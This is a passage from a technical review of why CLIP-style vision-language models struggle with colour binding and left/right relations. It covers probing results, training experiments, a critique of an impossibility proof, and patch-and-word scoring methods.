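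Adding the moment can make ordinary searches worse. For COCO captions where the program found a relation, the native score ranked the correct photograph first 29% to 53% of the time, and adding the moment lowered this to 19% to 30%. In a search of the whole collection, the spatial part can move photographs up the ranking even if they don't show the named objects. The method works best for ordering photographs already known to contain those objects.

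The researchers supply the rule that turns "left" into the order of subtraction, y_B − y_A, so CLIP doesn't learn what the word means from the moment. The experiment shows that the patches and the object names contain enough information to judge the relation, once the meaning of the relation word is supplied from outside the model.

### How the text encoder represents "left"

For the native score, the text encoder itself has to interpret the word "left" or "right". Mostajabdaveh and Zhou report that embeddings of matching "left" and "right" captions have a cosine similarity of 0.972 to 0.996 across the public encoders they examined. They also found that the difference between the embeddings of opposite relations is nearly the same vector whichever objects the captions name.

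This causes a problem that no image encoder can solve. Suppose that the difference between "left" and "right" captions is exactly the same vector d for every pair of objects. In a picture of a cube to the left of a sphere, the model should prefer

- "a cube to the left of a sphere" to "a cube to the right of a sphere", which requires x·d to be positive;
- "a sphere to the right of a cube" to "a sphere to the left of a cube", which requires x·d to be negative.

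It can't satisfy both, so the model would get exactly one of these choices right on every picture and average 50%. To do better, the text encoder has to make the effect of "left" depend on which object comes first. The spatial moment does this by subtracting one object's embedding from the other's. Real captions may contain a small part that varies with the objects, but the measurements suggest that the constant part dominates.

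The text encoder also loses some information about the relation word when it condenses a caption into one vector. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, trained probes to identify which of 16 spatial relations a caption stated. They then changed only the relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and tested whether the probes identified the new one. With one-sentence captions, a probe on the vector of CLIP's end marker did so about 55% of the time, while a probe that received only the number of times each word appeared was always right. For colours, the probe on the end marker's vector did almost as well as the one on word counts.

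The loss was larger for captions of up to five sentences, where accuracy was 13% from the end marker and 43% from the word count. A probe at the relation word was still right 99% of the time. So the text encoder has a pooling problem too, although compressing five sentences into one vector accounts for part of this result.

Garg and Shani also swapped the two objects in a caption, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A probe distinguished the original captions from the swapped ones with only 57% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Even this may overstate how much the vector encodes about word order, because many swapped captions describe unlikely scenes.

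Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their text embeddings, then checked whether each reconstruction matched the original exactly. They also tested CLIP on pairs of photographs whose captions differed in one word. The table gives results for CLIP L/14. Chance is 25% in the last two columns.

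| What the caption tests | Caption rebuilt exactly | Right caption for both photographs | Right photograph for both captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, such as "a blue fire hydrant" | 82% | 85% | 65% |
| Action, such as "a bird sitting" | 72% | 89% | 84% |
| Left or right, with two objects | 4% | 8% | 4% |

When the language model rebuilt neither caption in a pair, CLIP failed to match both captions with the right photographs in 96% of cases. When it rebuilt both, CLIP still failed in 59% of cases. Kamath and colleagues conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary for a correct match but not sufficient, since the image encoder or the match between the encoders can also fail.

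"Necessary" is too strong, because the test counts a whole reconstruction as a failure if one noun is wrong, even when the relation is right. The language model rebuilt only 24% of captions such as "an orange cat and a brown dog", yet Koishigarina and colleagues' probes read colour binding from CLIP's text embeddings almost perfectly in a narrower set of scenes. The results are therefore better evidence that relations are harder to recover than adjectives, and weaker evidence of exactly how much information is missing. With a text encoder trained specifically for reconstruction, 93% of captions could be rebuilt from a single vector, so the low scores don't reflect a limit on what one vector can hold.

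### Small models that learn left from right

If ordinary training seldom requires a model to learn relations, training on left/right captions should help. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, tested this on very simple artificial pictures. Each picture was a row of ten cells, one or two of which held a number that stood for an object. Each caption either named an object in the picture or stated a relation, such as "17 is on the left of 19".

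In one version, small CLIP-style models were trained on 20 kinds of object. They learned relations from pairs of the first 15 and saw the other five only one at a time. They were then tested on matching captions to new pairs made from those five. The models did this accurately when training included enough kinds of object, and adding more kinds helped much more than adding more arrangements of the same objects. In a version with pictures of four by four cells, accuracy on new pairs was 98%.

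To find out how the models told left from right, the researchers reduced each encoder to a single attention layer. The image encoder's class token summarises the image as a weighted mix of its cells, with weights that depend on both the object in a cell and the cell's position. In models that had learned the relation, some attention heads gave steadily more weight to cells further right, whichever object was there, while other heads favoured the left.

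Suppose that a head gives the left object a weight of 0.3 and the right object a weight of 0.7. Then

cube on the left, sphere on the right = 0.3 cube + 0.7 sphere

sphere on the left, cube on the right = 0.7 cube + 0.3 sphere

Unlike a plain average, this mix preserves the order. It works much like the spatial moment, except that the model learned the weights. When the researchers removed the effect of position on the weights, accuracy fell to nearly 50%. The model still identified the two objects but could no longer tell which was on the left. Removing position information from the vectors that attention mixes had the same effect, so the trained model relied on more than the weights.

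Every relation in these experiments used "left", so the text encoder only had to record which object came first, and one layer was enough. When the researchers added equivalent captions with "right", a one-layer text encoder failed to generalise, but a two-layer one succeeded. With both words in use, the encoder had to combine the relation word with the word order, since "17 is on the left of 19" means the same as "19 is on the right of 17". CLIP's text encoder has twelve layers, so a lack of layers is unlikely to explain its failure.

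### Why larger models gain so little

Training on more realistic pictures has helped much less. Hoehing and colleagues generated pictures of 867 kinds of object, pasted them onto backgrounds in pairs, and made a second version of each picture with the two objects swapped. They put both versions in the same batch, so that CLIP had to use the relation to match them with their captions. Each batch of 512 had 64 of these pictures, and the rest came from COCO. As described earlier, accuracy on real photographs rose by seven or eight points, which is too much to be chance but little for such direct training.

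Kamath and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning in their What's Up study. The first used captions describing left, right, above and below in photographs from the COCO and GQA collections. CLIP's accuracy on similar photographs rose from about 47% to between 60% and 64%, where chance is 50%, but its accuracy on the What's Up benchmark fell from 31% to 27%, where chance is 25%. Another kind, fine-tuning on four million web captions containing relation words, changed little.

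In the third experiment, the researchers added copies of these web captions with the relation reversed. The training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed captions. They suggest that CLIP narrowed the options to the true caption and its opposite but couldn't distinguish the two. A tie between two captions would give a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69, so the training may also have failed in other ways.

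In the largest set of training experiments, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 photographs, showing each model about 29 million examples. The share of captions that stated a true relation ranged from none to all. Native accuracy on What's Up's left/right photographs averaged 50.0% and didn't rise with that share. Models trained on captions with randomly chosen relations, which were false about half the time, did just as well. Even when every caption stated a true relation, the embeddings of "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

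When all captions stated relations, a probe could read left and right from the image embeddings with 75% accuracy, slightly better than the 66% to 73% when none did. The caption embeddings still did not point in the matching direction.

In another experiment, the same researchers put each photograph's mirror image in its batch, with "left" and "right" exchanged in the caption. Native accuracy was still 47% to 53%. They also fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model in three ways. One version learned to match artificial pictures almost perfectly, but none of the three scored above 51.5% on What's Up.

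| Training | Opposite arrangement placed in the same batch | Native accuracy on left/right relations |
|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues, small models | By chance | High on new pairs; 98% in the two-dimensional version |
| Hoehing and colleagues, fine-tuned CLIP | Always | 56–57% on real photographs |
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 24 models from scratch | Not deliberately | 50.0% on What's Up |
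| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, models with mirrored pictures | Always | 47–53% on What's Up |
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, fine-tuned CLIP | In one of three versions | 48.5–51.5% on What's Up |

Part of the contrast is explained by how often a batch contains opposite arrangements of the same two objects. With 15 kinds of object and ten pictures of each ordered pair, Yamamoto and colleagues' training set had 2,200 pictures, including those of single objects. For a given pair, a batch of 50 would also contain the reverse arrangement about 20% of the time. Batches from a large collection of photographs would do so far less often. But the experiment with mirrored pictures shows that putting opposites in the same batch isn't always enough to teach a model left from right.

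The amount and variety of training may matter too. The small models went through their training data 10,000 times, and the objects looked the same in every picture. A model trained on photographs also has to find each object and recognise it from different angles and at different sizes. The experiment with mirrored pictures used only 65,536 examples and repeated them more than 400 times, so the models could have memorised which caption belonged to each picture without learning a general rule.

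The results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. Yamamoto and colleagues tested new pairs of objects in the same simple world. Kamath and colleagues' fine-tuned model improved on photographs like those in its training set but did worse on staged ones, and training on artificial pictures did not help Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's model on What's Up. Hoehing and colleagues got some transfer from artificial pictures to photographs, perhaps because they used many kinds of object and varied backgrounds. That would fit the small models' need for a variety of objects, although no experiment here isolates the effect of that variety in photographs.

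These results show that two separate encoders can learn left and right, but that adding relation words to captions does not reliably teach them this. None of the experiments trained a model on hundreds of millions of varied photographs with opposite arrangements in the same batches, so it is still unknown whether contrastive training could teach left and right at CLIP's scale.

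## Whether one vector per image can represent binding and relations

The experiments so far tested particular models, trained in particular ways. Kang and colleagues argue that no CLIP-style model could do better, whatever its training, but their proof has a gap. They claim that if embeddings have length one and the score is cosine similarity, a model that recognises objects correctly cannot also represent binding, spatial relations or negation. However, simple arrangements of vectors can do what the proof rules out.

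### What an ideal space has to satisfy

Kang and colleagues set training aside and assume that the encoders can place every picture and text at the best possible point. They then list the conditions that a good arrangement must meet. For coloured shapes, the conditions on objects and colours are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | A picture of a cube and a sphere scores higher with "cube" than with "cylinder" |
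| 1.2 | Pictures of a red cube and a blue cube are more similar than pictures of a cube and a sphere |
| 2.1 | Pictures of a red cube and a blue cube have different embeddings |
| 2.2 | "Red" scores higher on a red cube than on a blue cube |
| 2.3 | A red cube with a blue sphere has a different embedding from a blue cube with a red sphere |

Every condition is an inequality, and Condition 2.3 is weak because any difference between the two scenes satisfies it, however small. No condition involves comparing a two-object picture with both its correct caption and the colour-swapped one, which is what the benchmarks test.

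### How the proof reaches a contradiction

The proof begins with a picture of two objects. Let i₁ and i₂ be the embeddings of pictures showing each object alone, and i₃ to i_M those of all the other objects. Kang and colleagues look for the vector z of length one that is as similar as possible to the first two and as dissimilar as possible to the rest. It maximises

$$z\cdot i_1+z\cdot i_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}z\cdot i_j \;=\; z\cdot\Big(2i_1+2i_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}i_j\Big).$$

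They treat the last sum as zero, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space point in all directions. The best z then points in the same direction as i₁ + i₂. They conclude in their first lemma that the embedding of a two-object picture must be the sum of its objects' embeddings, scaled to length one.

The next step adds colour. By condition 1.2, a red cube has to stay close to other cubes, so its embedding is the cube's embedding plus a small change. By condition 2.2, that change has to point partly towards the word "red". Kang and colleagues then make what they call a strong assumption, that the change is an exact multiple of the text embedding of "red". If "red" is equally similar to cubes and spheres, the multiple is the same for both. By the first lemma, the two-object scene is then

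cube + sphere + p × "red" + q × "blue"

before scaling, where p and q are fixed numbers. The scene with swapped colours has exactly the same sum, which violates condition 2.3. This is the tie that any sum of concepts produces.

### Where the proof fails

Part of the first lemma is easy to repair. The average of many random vectors is close to zero, but their sum is not. If 100 objects have embeddings at right angles to one another, the sum has length 10, while 2i₁ + 2i₂ has length 2.8. The best z then has a cosine similarity of 0.14 with i₁ + i₂. However, the vectors can be arranged to cancel exactly, as Kang and colleagues do in their argument about negation.

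A more serious problem is that the lemma replaces an inequality with an optimum. Condition 1.1 only requires the objects in the picture to score higher than the absent ones. Many vectors satisfy this, and an encoder need not produce the one that maximises the lemma's formula.

Even if we accept the lemma, the contradiction still depends on the assumption about colour. Suppose that each embedding has 35 entries, with one for each of three shapes, eight colours and 24 coloured shapes. A red cube has 3 in the entry for "cube", 1 in the entry for "red" and 0.5 in the entry for "red cube". A scene is the sum of its objects, scaled to length one, just as the lemma requires. The single words "red" and "cube" have a 1 in their own entry and 0 elsewhere. Then

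- pictures of a red cube and a blue cube have a similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.10 for a red cube and a red sphere;
- "red" scores 0.31 on a red cube and 0 on a blue cube;
- "cube" scores 0.66 on a red cube with a blue sphere, and "cylinder" scores 0;
- the red cube with the blue sphere and its colour-swapped version have a similarity of 0.976.

These vectors meet all the conditions in the table. If the text encoder follows the same rule, the right caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.976. This small lead is enough to choose correctly every time. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, it gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the right caption.

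Kang and colleagues considered changes that are not exact multiples of "red" by adding random vectors of various sizes, and found that the similarity of the two swapped scenes stayed close to 1. But condition 2.3 only requires this similarity to be less than 1, and the example shows that 0.976 can be low enough. Random vectors are also a poor substitute for a component that both encoders assign to the same pairing, because only a shared component consistently raises the score of the right caption.

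Kang and colleagues also conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings would not solve the problem. LABCLIP contradicts this for binding, since it recovered most of the missing binding on rendered scenes just by re-projecting the text embeddings. Kang and colleagues' evidence comes from two attempts on a synthetic dataset. Fine-tuning CLIP B/16 lowered its accuracy on What's Up from 30.5% to 25.5%, and a small network that scored the two whole embeddings together reached 25.4%, where chance is 25%. These two failures don't show that every attempt must fail, especially for binding, since LABCLIP improved binding even though it didn't improve spatial relations either.

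### Multiplying colours by shapes

The example with 35 entries adds a small amount of binding to a bag of concepts. Multiplication can make binding the main content of the embedding. Each of the eight colours can be represented by a vector of eight numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0s elsewhere, and each of the three shapes by a similar vector of three numbers. The outer product of a colour and a shape multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, giving a table of 8 × 3 = 24 numbers. The table for a red cube has a 1 where the "red" row meets the "cube" column.

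A scene's table is the sum of its objects' tables, scaled to length one. The table for the word "red" has equal numbers across the "red" row, and the table for "cube" has equal numbers down the "cube" column. The table below gives the scores for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. In the last column, any two different colour vectors have a similarity of 0.5 instead of being at right angles.

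| Text | Score, unrelated colours | Score, related colours |
|---|---|---|
| "a red cube and a blue sphere" | 1 | 1 |
| "a blue cube and a red sphere" | 0 | 0.50 |
| "red cube" | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "red sphere" | 0 | 0.35 |
| "red" | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| "green" | 0 | 0.41 |
| "cube" | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| "cylinder" | 0 | 0 |

Both versions recognise the concepts and bind them. With unrelated colours, a red cube is no more similar to a blue cube than to a sphere, which violates condition 1.2. With related colours, the red cube's similarity is 0.5 to the blue cube and 0 to the sphere, so this version meets every condition for objects and colours in Kang and colleagues' list.

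Multiplication is also a regular rule, unlike the one in pretrained CLIP, so two encoders that both use it will produce matching vectors for new combinations such as a green cube.

With 1,000 kinds of object and 100 attributes, the table would need 100,000 numbers, far more than the 512 or 768 in CLIP's embeddings. Lo analyses a more compact version that gives each word a random list of +1s and −1s. Multiplying two words' lists entry by entry gives the vector for their pairing. The vectors for different pairings are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.04 when the lists have 512 entries, so the space doesn't need a separate dimension for every pairing.

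In these compact products, binding conflicts with concept recognition. The vector for "red cube" is almost at right angles to the vectors for both "red" and "cube", so single words no longer score higher when they fit the picture. In Lo's simulations, all the objects present outranked all the absent ones in at most 1% of cases. Lo solves this by adding the object word's own vector to the product. If we add the vectors of both words, the right caption for a two-object scene scores about 1, the swapped caption about 0.67, a colour in the picture about 0.41 and an absent colour about 0. This reduces the right caption's lead over the swapped one, but the same image vector can then support both binding and concept recognition.

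Lo also proves that, with N numbers per embedding, some arrangement ranks the objects present above the absent ones in every scene of up to N/2 objects, or 256 objects when N = 512. The same arrangement scores each picture's own caption above the caption of any other scene. The proof places each caption at the same point as its picture, so the differences in score could be tiny, and it gives no rule for new scenes. Lo's conditions also omit condition 1.2, which the 24-number example meets.

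These constructions prove that suitable spaces exist. They don't show that contrastive training on web captions would find one.

### The same argument for position

In their supplement, Kang and colleagues make a similar argument about spatial relations. They describe a picture's embedding as a large part that depends on the objects and a small part, e, that depends on their arrangement. The proof compares three pictures, and these fit its pattern:

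- Picture A has both objects in the left half, with the cube to the left of the sphere.
- Picture B has both objects in the left half, with the sphere to the left of the cube.
- Picture C has both objects in the right half, with the cube to the left of the sphere.

A and B share a location, and A and C share a relation. Kang and colleagues therefore require A's arrangement part to be similar to those of B and C, so that e_A·e_B and e_A·e_C are both positive.

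They again find each part by maximising a formula that adds every true caption and subtracts every false one. Let t₁ and t₂ stand for "the cube is on the left" and "the sphere is on the left", and t₃ for "the cube is to the left of the sphere". Then, apart from scaling,

$$e_A=t_1+t_2+t_3,\qquad e_B=t_1+t_2-t_3,\qquad e_C=-t_1-t_2+t_3.$$

Every caption true of B is false of C, and vice versa. This makes e_C equal to −e_B, so A can't be similar to both.

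But this conflict comes from the formula. A false caption only has to score lower than a true one, and the embedding doesn't have to point away from it. For a two-dimensional counterexample, let e_B = (1, 0), e_C = (0, 1) and e_A = (0.71, 0.71), and let the captions about location be (1, 0) and the caption about the relation be (0, 1). Then A has a similarity of 0.71 with both B and C, and every true caption scores higher than every false one.

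Kang and colleagues also point out a problem with general words such as "beside". If "left of" and "right of" shift an embedding in opposite directions, their average is the embedding of the caption with no relation. For a picture of a cube above a sphere, "a cube beside a sphere" would then score higher than "a cube to the left of a sphere", although both are false. This again depends on the average being the best place for "beside". Even if it were, the error would only affect the order of two wrong captions.

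A more general rule can represent left and right for any pair of objects. For the three shapes, let the first three numbers record which shapes occur, and let the next three record half of each shape's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. In the order cube, sphere, cylinder,

cube at the left edge, sphere at the right edge = (1, 1, 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0)

sphere at the left edge, cube at the right edge = (1, 1, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0)

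If the caption "a cube to the left of a sphere" has the first of these vectors, it scores 1 on the first picture and 0.6 on the second. The word "cube" scores 0.63 on both, and "cylinder" scores 0. The caption also scores higher on the correct picture when both objects are in the right half. It scores 0.92 with the cube at 0.2 and the sphere at 0.6, and 0.83 if they trade places. Kang and colleagues require pictures with the same relation to be more similar to each other, which this arrangement doesn't always achieve, but the native score is never computed between two pictures.

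The spatial moment, the position-weighted average of patches that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used to recover left and right, works in the same way. Its score can be written as a single dot product:

$$x\cdot y+\beta\,m\cdot(y_B-y_A)=(x,\,m)\cdot\big(y,\;\beta(y_B-y_A)\big).$$

The pair (x, m) is just a longer vector for the picture, and it doesn't depend on the caption. The moment also worked on real photographs, so one vector per picture can represent this relation outside toy examples, although the method still used a hand-written rule to handle "left" in captions.

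### How much one vector can hold

A vector could still fail because it is too small to hold the information in a scene. Huang and colleagues measure binding in bits, which makes this possible to check. Their scenes have 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Specifying exactly which objects are present takes 39.9 bits on their test set, which would fit in two ordinary 32-bit numbers. DINOv2's class token has 1,024 numbers, but the best probe recovered only 19.4 bits from it.

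A lack of room in the vector therefore can't explain the shortfall. When two versions of CLIP L/14 were compared on flat scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, raising the picture size from 224 to 336 pixels raised the share of binding information from 47.7% to 56.4%. The vectors stayed the same width, so those of the 224-pixel version evidently had room for more binding information.

The form of the information also matters, because a weighted sum like the native score cannot recover most of the binding information in DINOv2's class token. Huang and colleagues restricted their quadratic probe so that it had to reuse one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, and multiply the two readings. The amount recovered fell only from 17.9 to 15.5 bits, so much of the information can be recovered by multiplying a colour reading by a shape reading. In the product representation,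 the encoder does the multiplication before it produces the vector, so a weighted sum is enough.

Crowding is one real limit of single vectors. When an embedding is the sum of k object vectors at right angles to one another, swapping two objects' colours changes only two of the k terms, so the swapped caption scores 2/k below the right one. Lo's simulations with 4,096 numbers per vector matched this, with the right caption scoring higher by 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25 for two, four and eight objects. Each object's own label also scores lower as objects are added. Kang and colleagues found that in COCO photographs with more than six to eight objects, the labels of objects in the picture scored about as low as labels did on pictures of random noise. Crowding can explain failures in busy scenes, but not in scenes with just one cube and one sphere.

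Nested descriptions are harder still. Lo considers vectors built by combining b parts at each level of a description, then combining the results at the next level. Each level divides the lead by b, so an exchange at depth D leaves a lead of 2/b^D. With two parts per level, the leads at the first three levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Random overlaps between vectors of 512 numbers can hide small leads. With Lo's cautious threshold of 0.44, only two levels remain readable, while a less strict threshold allows about four. This limit applies to one way of building vectors, and an encoder that memorised particular captions could avoid it.

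A text encoder also has to keep rewordings close together, which could force swapped captions together as well. To measure this, Lo used a neutral caption that lists the objects and colours without pairing them. If the right and swapped captions both have a similarity of at least 1 − δ to the neutral one, each lies within a distance of √(2δ) from it, so they are at most 2√(2δ) apart. A picture's similarity to the two captions can't differ by more than the distance between them. For CLIP L/14, the average distance between swapped captions was 0.29, while the limit was 1.13. Across all 18 text encoders that Lo measured, the average distance was only 25% to 35% of the limit. The share was highest for NegCLIP, which trained on swapped captions. The need to recognise rewordings is therefore not what currently holds these models back.

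### Models that learn to multiply

To test whether training can find a space that binds, Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-style models from scratch. Each model had one transformer for scenes and another for queries, both with about 20 million weights. Each transformer produced a vector of 512 numbers, and the score was the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A scene had one or two objects, and a query named either a single concept, such as a colour, or a complete object.

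The main experiments used lists of symbols as scenes instead of pictures. With three concepts per object and 50 possible values for each concept, there are 50³ = 125,000 possible objects and about 15.6 billion ordered scenes of two objects. The researchers trained each model on a fixed share of the possible objects and tested it on scenes made entirely of the others. To succeed, the model had to score the objects in the scene above those made by swapping concepts between them.

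| Possible objects | Share of objects needed in training for high accuracy on unseen ones |
|---|---|
| 400 | About 50% |
| 2,500 | About 30% |
| 125,000 | About 40% |

With 125,000 possible objects, models trained on 30% of them scored below chance on new objects, while models trained on 40% were almost always right. Recognising the individual concepts of new objects took much less training. The successful models could do both, even though Kang and colleagues rule out that combination. Their vectors also had only 512 numbers, far fewer than the number of possible objects.

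These results may help explain earlier failures on held-out combinations. The benchmark in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* uses 58% of its coloured shapes for training, but that is only 14 combinations, few enough for a model to learn each one separately. Uselis and colleagues found that when the set of objects was smaller, models had to train on a larger share of it. The comparison is loose because the benchmark study fine-tuned an existing CLIP model instead of training one from scratch.

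Uselis and colleagues then examined how the successful models represent objects. The kind of small network that had failed to imitate CLIP on unseen objects could imitate these models, so the models had learned a regular rule. To identify it, the researchers fitted three formulas to the embeddings. The first only added concept vectors, the second also multiplied the concept vectors within each object, and the third multiplied those of both objects together. All three predicted which concepts were present, but the first failed to identify unseen objects, and the third worked best.

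They repeated this with about 500 models trained under different settings. The better a model bound unseen objects, the better the multiplicative formula fitted its embeddings, though the link was somewhat weaker with 125,000 possible objects. This correlation is what we would expect if the models had learned something like the product representation, but it doesn't prove that they bind by multiplying.

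The task was easier than CLIP's in two important ways. Special symbols marked where each object began and ended, so the scene encoder's input already showed which concepts belonged together, and the encoder only had to preserve this in a single vector. Training also included queries with exchanged concepts as hard negatives, which are rare in ordinary captions. A version with pictures had no such symbols. The researchers trained encoders on images of squares with coloured borders, using 50 colours for the square and 50 for the border. Small networks could again predict the embeddings, and the multiplicative formula again identified unseen objects, even when the images were noisy and the squares overlapped. The models trained on coloured digits also learned to bind from pictures, without hard negatives, when their captions were suitable.

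Uselis and colleagues did not test relations between objects. The best evidence that training can produce a single vector that encodes left and right still comes from Yamamoto and colleagues' small models. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou attribute the failure of their own photograph-trained models to the loss, which does not require the models to separate "left" from "right" when the two words occur in almost identical contexts.

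## Scoring patches and words instead of two whole vectors

A single vector can represent binding and relations, but CLIP's ordinary training hasn't produced vectors that do so reliably. Another approach is to compare parts of the picture with parts of the caption, such as patches with words, before pooling removes or hides the details.

Matching each word to its best patch still doesn't bind colours to shapes. Suppose a picture has a red cube in one patch and a blue sphere in another. A caption's score is the sum of its words' best matches, and a perfect match is worth 1. "Red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" each have a perfect match, so the right caption scores 4. The colour-swapped caption also scores 4, because it contains the same four words and the method still scores captions as bags of concepts. To bind, a method also has to check whether "red" and "cube" match the same patch.

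Real word vectors depend on the words before them, so the two captions wouldn't get exactly the same score. But when Song and colleagues matched the words in SugarCrepe's captions to image patches without any training, every version did worse than CLIP's native score. Methods that score parts therefore differ mainly in how they connect the words that describe one object.

### A table of words and patches

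Kang and colleagues compared image patches with caption tokens because they believed that no single-vector model could bind. Their proof has a gap, but the method doesn't depend on it. They build a table called a Dense Cosine Similarity Map. For CLIP B/16, it has 30 rows for the caption's tokens and 197 columns for the image's 196 patches and the class token. Each cell holds the cosine similarity between one caption token and either one patch or the class token.

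In an ideal case with one patch per object, the tables for the right and the colour-swapped caption would look like this:

| Right caption | Cube's patch | Sphere's patch | Swapped caption | Cube's patch | Sphere's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | 0 | "blue" | 0 | 1 |
| "cube" | 1 | 0 | "cube" | 1 | 0 |
| "blue" | 0 | 1 | "red" | 1 | 0 |
| "sphere" | 0 | 1 | "sphere" | 0 | 1 |

In the correct caption, each colour has the same row as the shape that follows it, but in the swapped caption it has the opposite row. Even so, the cells in both tables add up to the same total.

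Kang and colleagues found that, in real tables, the words for an object often have low similarity to the patches that contain it. As with Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's position-weighted average, this is probably because CLIP learned to match only the pooled vectors.

Kang and colleagues therefore train a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns, to turn the table into a score. Both CLIP encoders stay frozen, and the network's only input is the table. Words such as "left of" have no patch of their own, so the researchers replace each relation's row with its own fixed row of random numbers. These rows serve as labels, and the network learns which pattern of object rows should go with each label.

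They trained one version on rendered objects and another on COCO photographs, using hard negatives for attributes, positions and negation. In the table, the CLEVR test is the two-object set from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, and the fruit test follows Yamada and colleagues.

| Test | Chance | CLIP B/16 | Table method, rendered training | Table method, COCO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's Up | 25% | 30.5% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
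| Positions in COCO photographs | 50% | 48.9% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| CLEVR, colour binding | 25% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Two fruits, colour binding | 50% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 68.1% |

Accuracy on What's Up doubled, so the patches and words must contain positional information that the native score misses. Accuracy also doubled on CLEVR, but that benchmark is still far from solved. A model that recognised every colour and shape but couldn't bind them would score about 33% on the original benchmark, only seven points below this method. (Chance on the original is 20%, although Kang and colleagues give 25%.) The method may be at a disadvantage on CLEVR because its training captions always described two objects, while the CLEVR labels describe one.

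The fixed rows account for a little under half of the gain on What's Up. Without them, the version trained on rendered objects scored 48.6%. Replacing the convolutional network with a small transformer lowered accuracy to 29.4%, so the choice of network matters a great deal even with the information in the table.

The method also struggles with natural captions. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the version trained on rendered objects scored 59.8%. A version that used a language model to simplify the captions and find new relation words reached 63.8%. Plain recognition also got worse. With COCO training, accuracy on a collection of flower photographs fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. Kang and colleagues call such losses minimal, but only in comparison with generative models that do even worse.

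### Crops and phrases

A simpler way to keep an object's properties together is to isolate the object in a crop. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, divide each picture into overlapping crops of several sizes and each caption into phrases. "A black cat and a white dog" becomes "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption. CLIP encodes every crop and phrase separately. The method then matches each phrase to its most similar crop and averages those similarities to get the score. It requires no training.

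The researchers tested this on rendered scenes, with two pictures and two captions per example. The table gives the same group score as Winoground, where chance is 16.7%. Each column shows what differs between the two scenes.

| Model and method | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, native score | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| CLIP B/32, crops and phrases | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
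| SigLIP 2 giant, native score | 6.0% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| SigLIP 2 giant, crops and phrases | 96.2% | 91.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

The gain on colour is very large, but it doesn't show that the original image embedding or patch grid contained the binding. A crop around the red cube contains only one colour and one shape, so CLIP only has to recognise them, which it already does well. An earlier study of the same approach, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), found that the crops were essential to the gains.

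This may also explain why size and quantity remain difficult. The encoder resizes every crop to the same dimensions, so a small cube in a tight crop can look like a large cube in a wider one. A model has to process several objects together to count them or compare their sizes.

Miranda and colleagues tested the original patch grid by training a four-layer transformer on CLIP's frozen patch and word vectors. They compared it with the same transformer trained on the two whole embeddings, and with ordinary fine-tuning of both encoders. All three used COCO captions without added hard negatives.

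| Method, CLIP B/32 | SugarCrepe, swaps | Rendered scenes, group score |
|---|---|---|
| Native score | 63.3% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned encoders | 68.9% | 1.4% |
| Transformer on whole embeddings | 63.5% | 1.2% |
| Transformer on patches and words | 76.3% | 15.1% |

Giving the transformer patches and words instead of two whole embeddings raised its accuracy on SugarCrepe by 13 points. This gain overstates how much binding information the whole embeddings lack, because LABCLIP, which only multiplies the text embedding by a matrix, reached 69% on the same kind of swaps with COCO training. The transformer on whole embeddings must have failed to use binding information that they contained.

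The 15.1% score on rendered scenes is also less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score slightly higher. The transformer evidently stopped scoring the same picture higher for both captions, as CLIP tends to do, but that doesn't show that it binds correctly. With Perception Encoder, a newer CLIP-style model, the score rose from 8.5% to 30.0%, which is above chance.

### Matching words to patches without training

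*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matches words to patches directly. It first changes the word vectors so that "cube" in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" moves towards "red" and away from "yellow". As a result, the right and swapped captions no longer have the same set of word vectors. The method then compares each word with its five most similar patches, averages the results, and combines that average with the native score.

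The method helped ordinary CLIP only a little, but it greatly helped FG-CLIP, a variant trained to match image regions with phrases.

| Model, B/16 | ARO, attributes | SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | COCO captions, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| CLIP with word-patch matching | 67.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| FG-CLIP | 64.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| FG-CLIP with word-patch matching | 84.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |

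Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of the native score using the same benchmarks, which may have raised the results somewhat. But this can hardly explain why FG-CLIP gained 20 points on ARO while CLIP gained only five. CLIP's patches contain useful information about objects, but mostly in directions that don't match the corresponding words. Kang and colleagues' network could learn to correct for this mismatch, which a fixed rule can't do.

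### Training a model to compare objects

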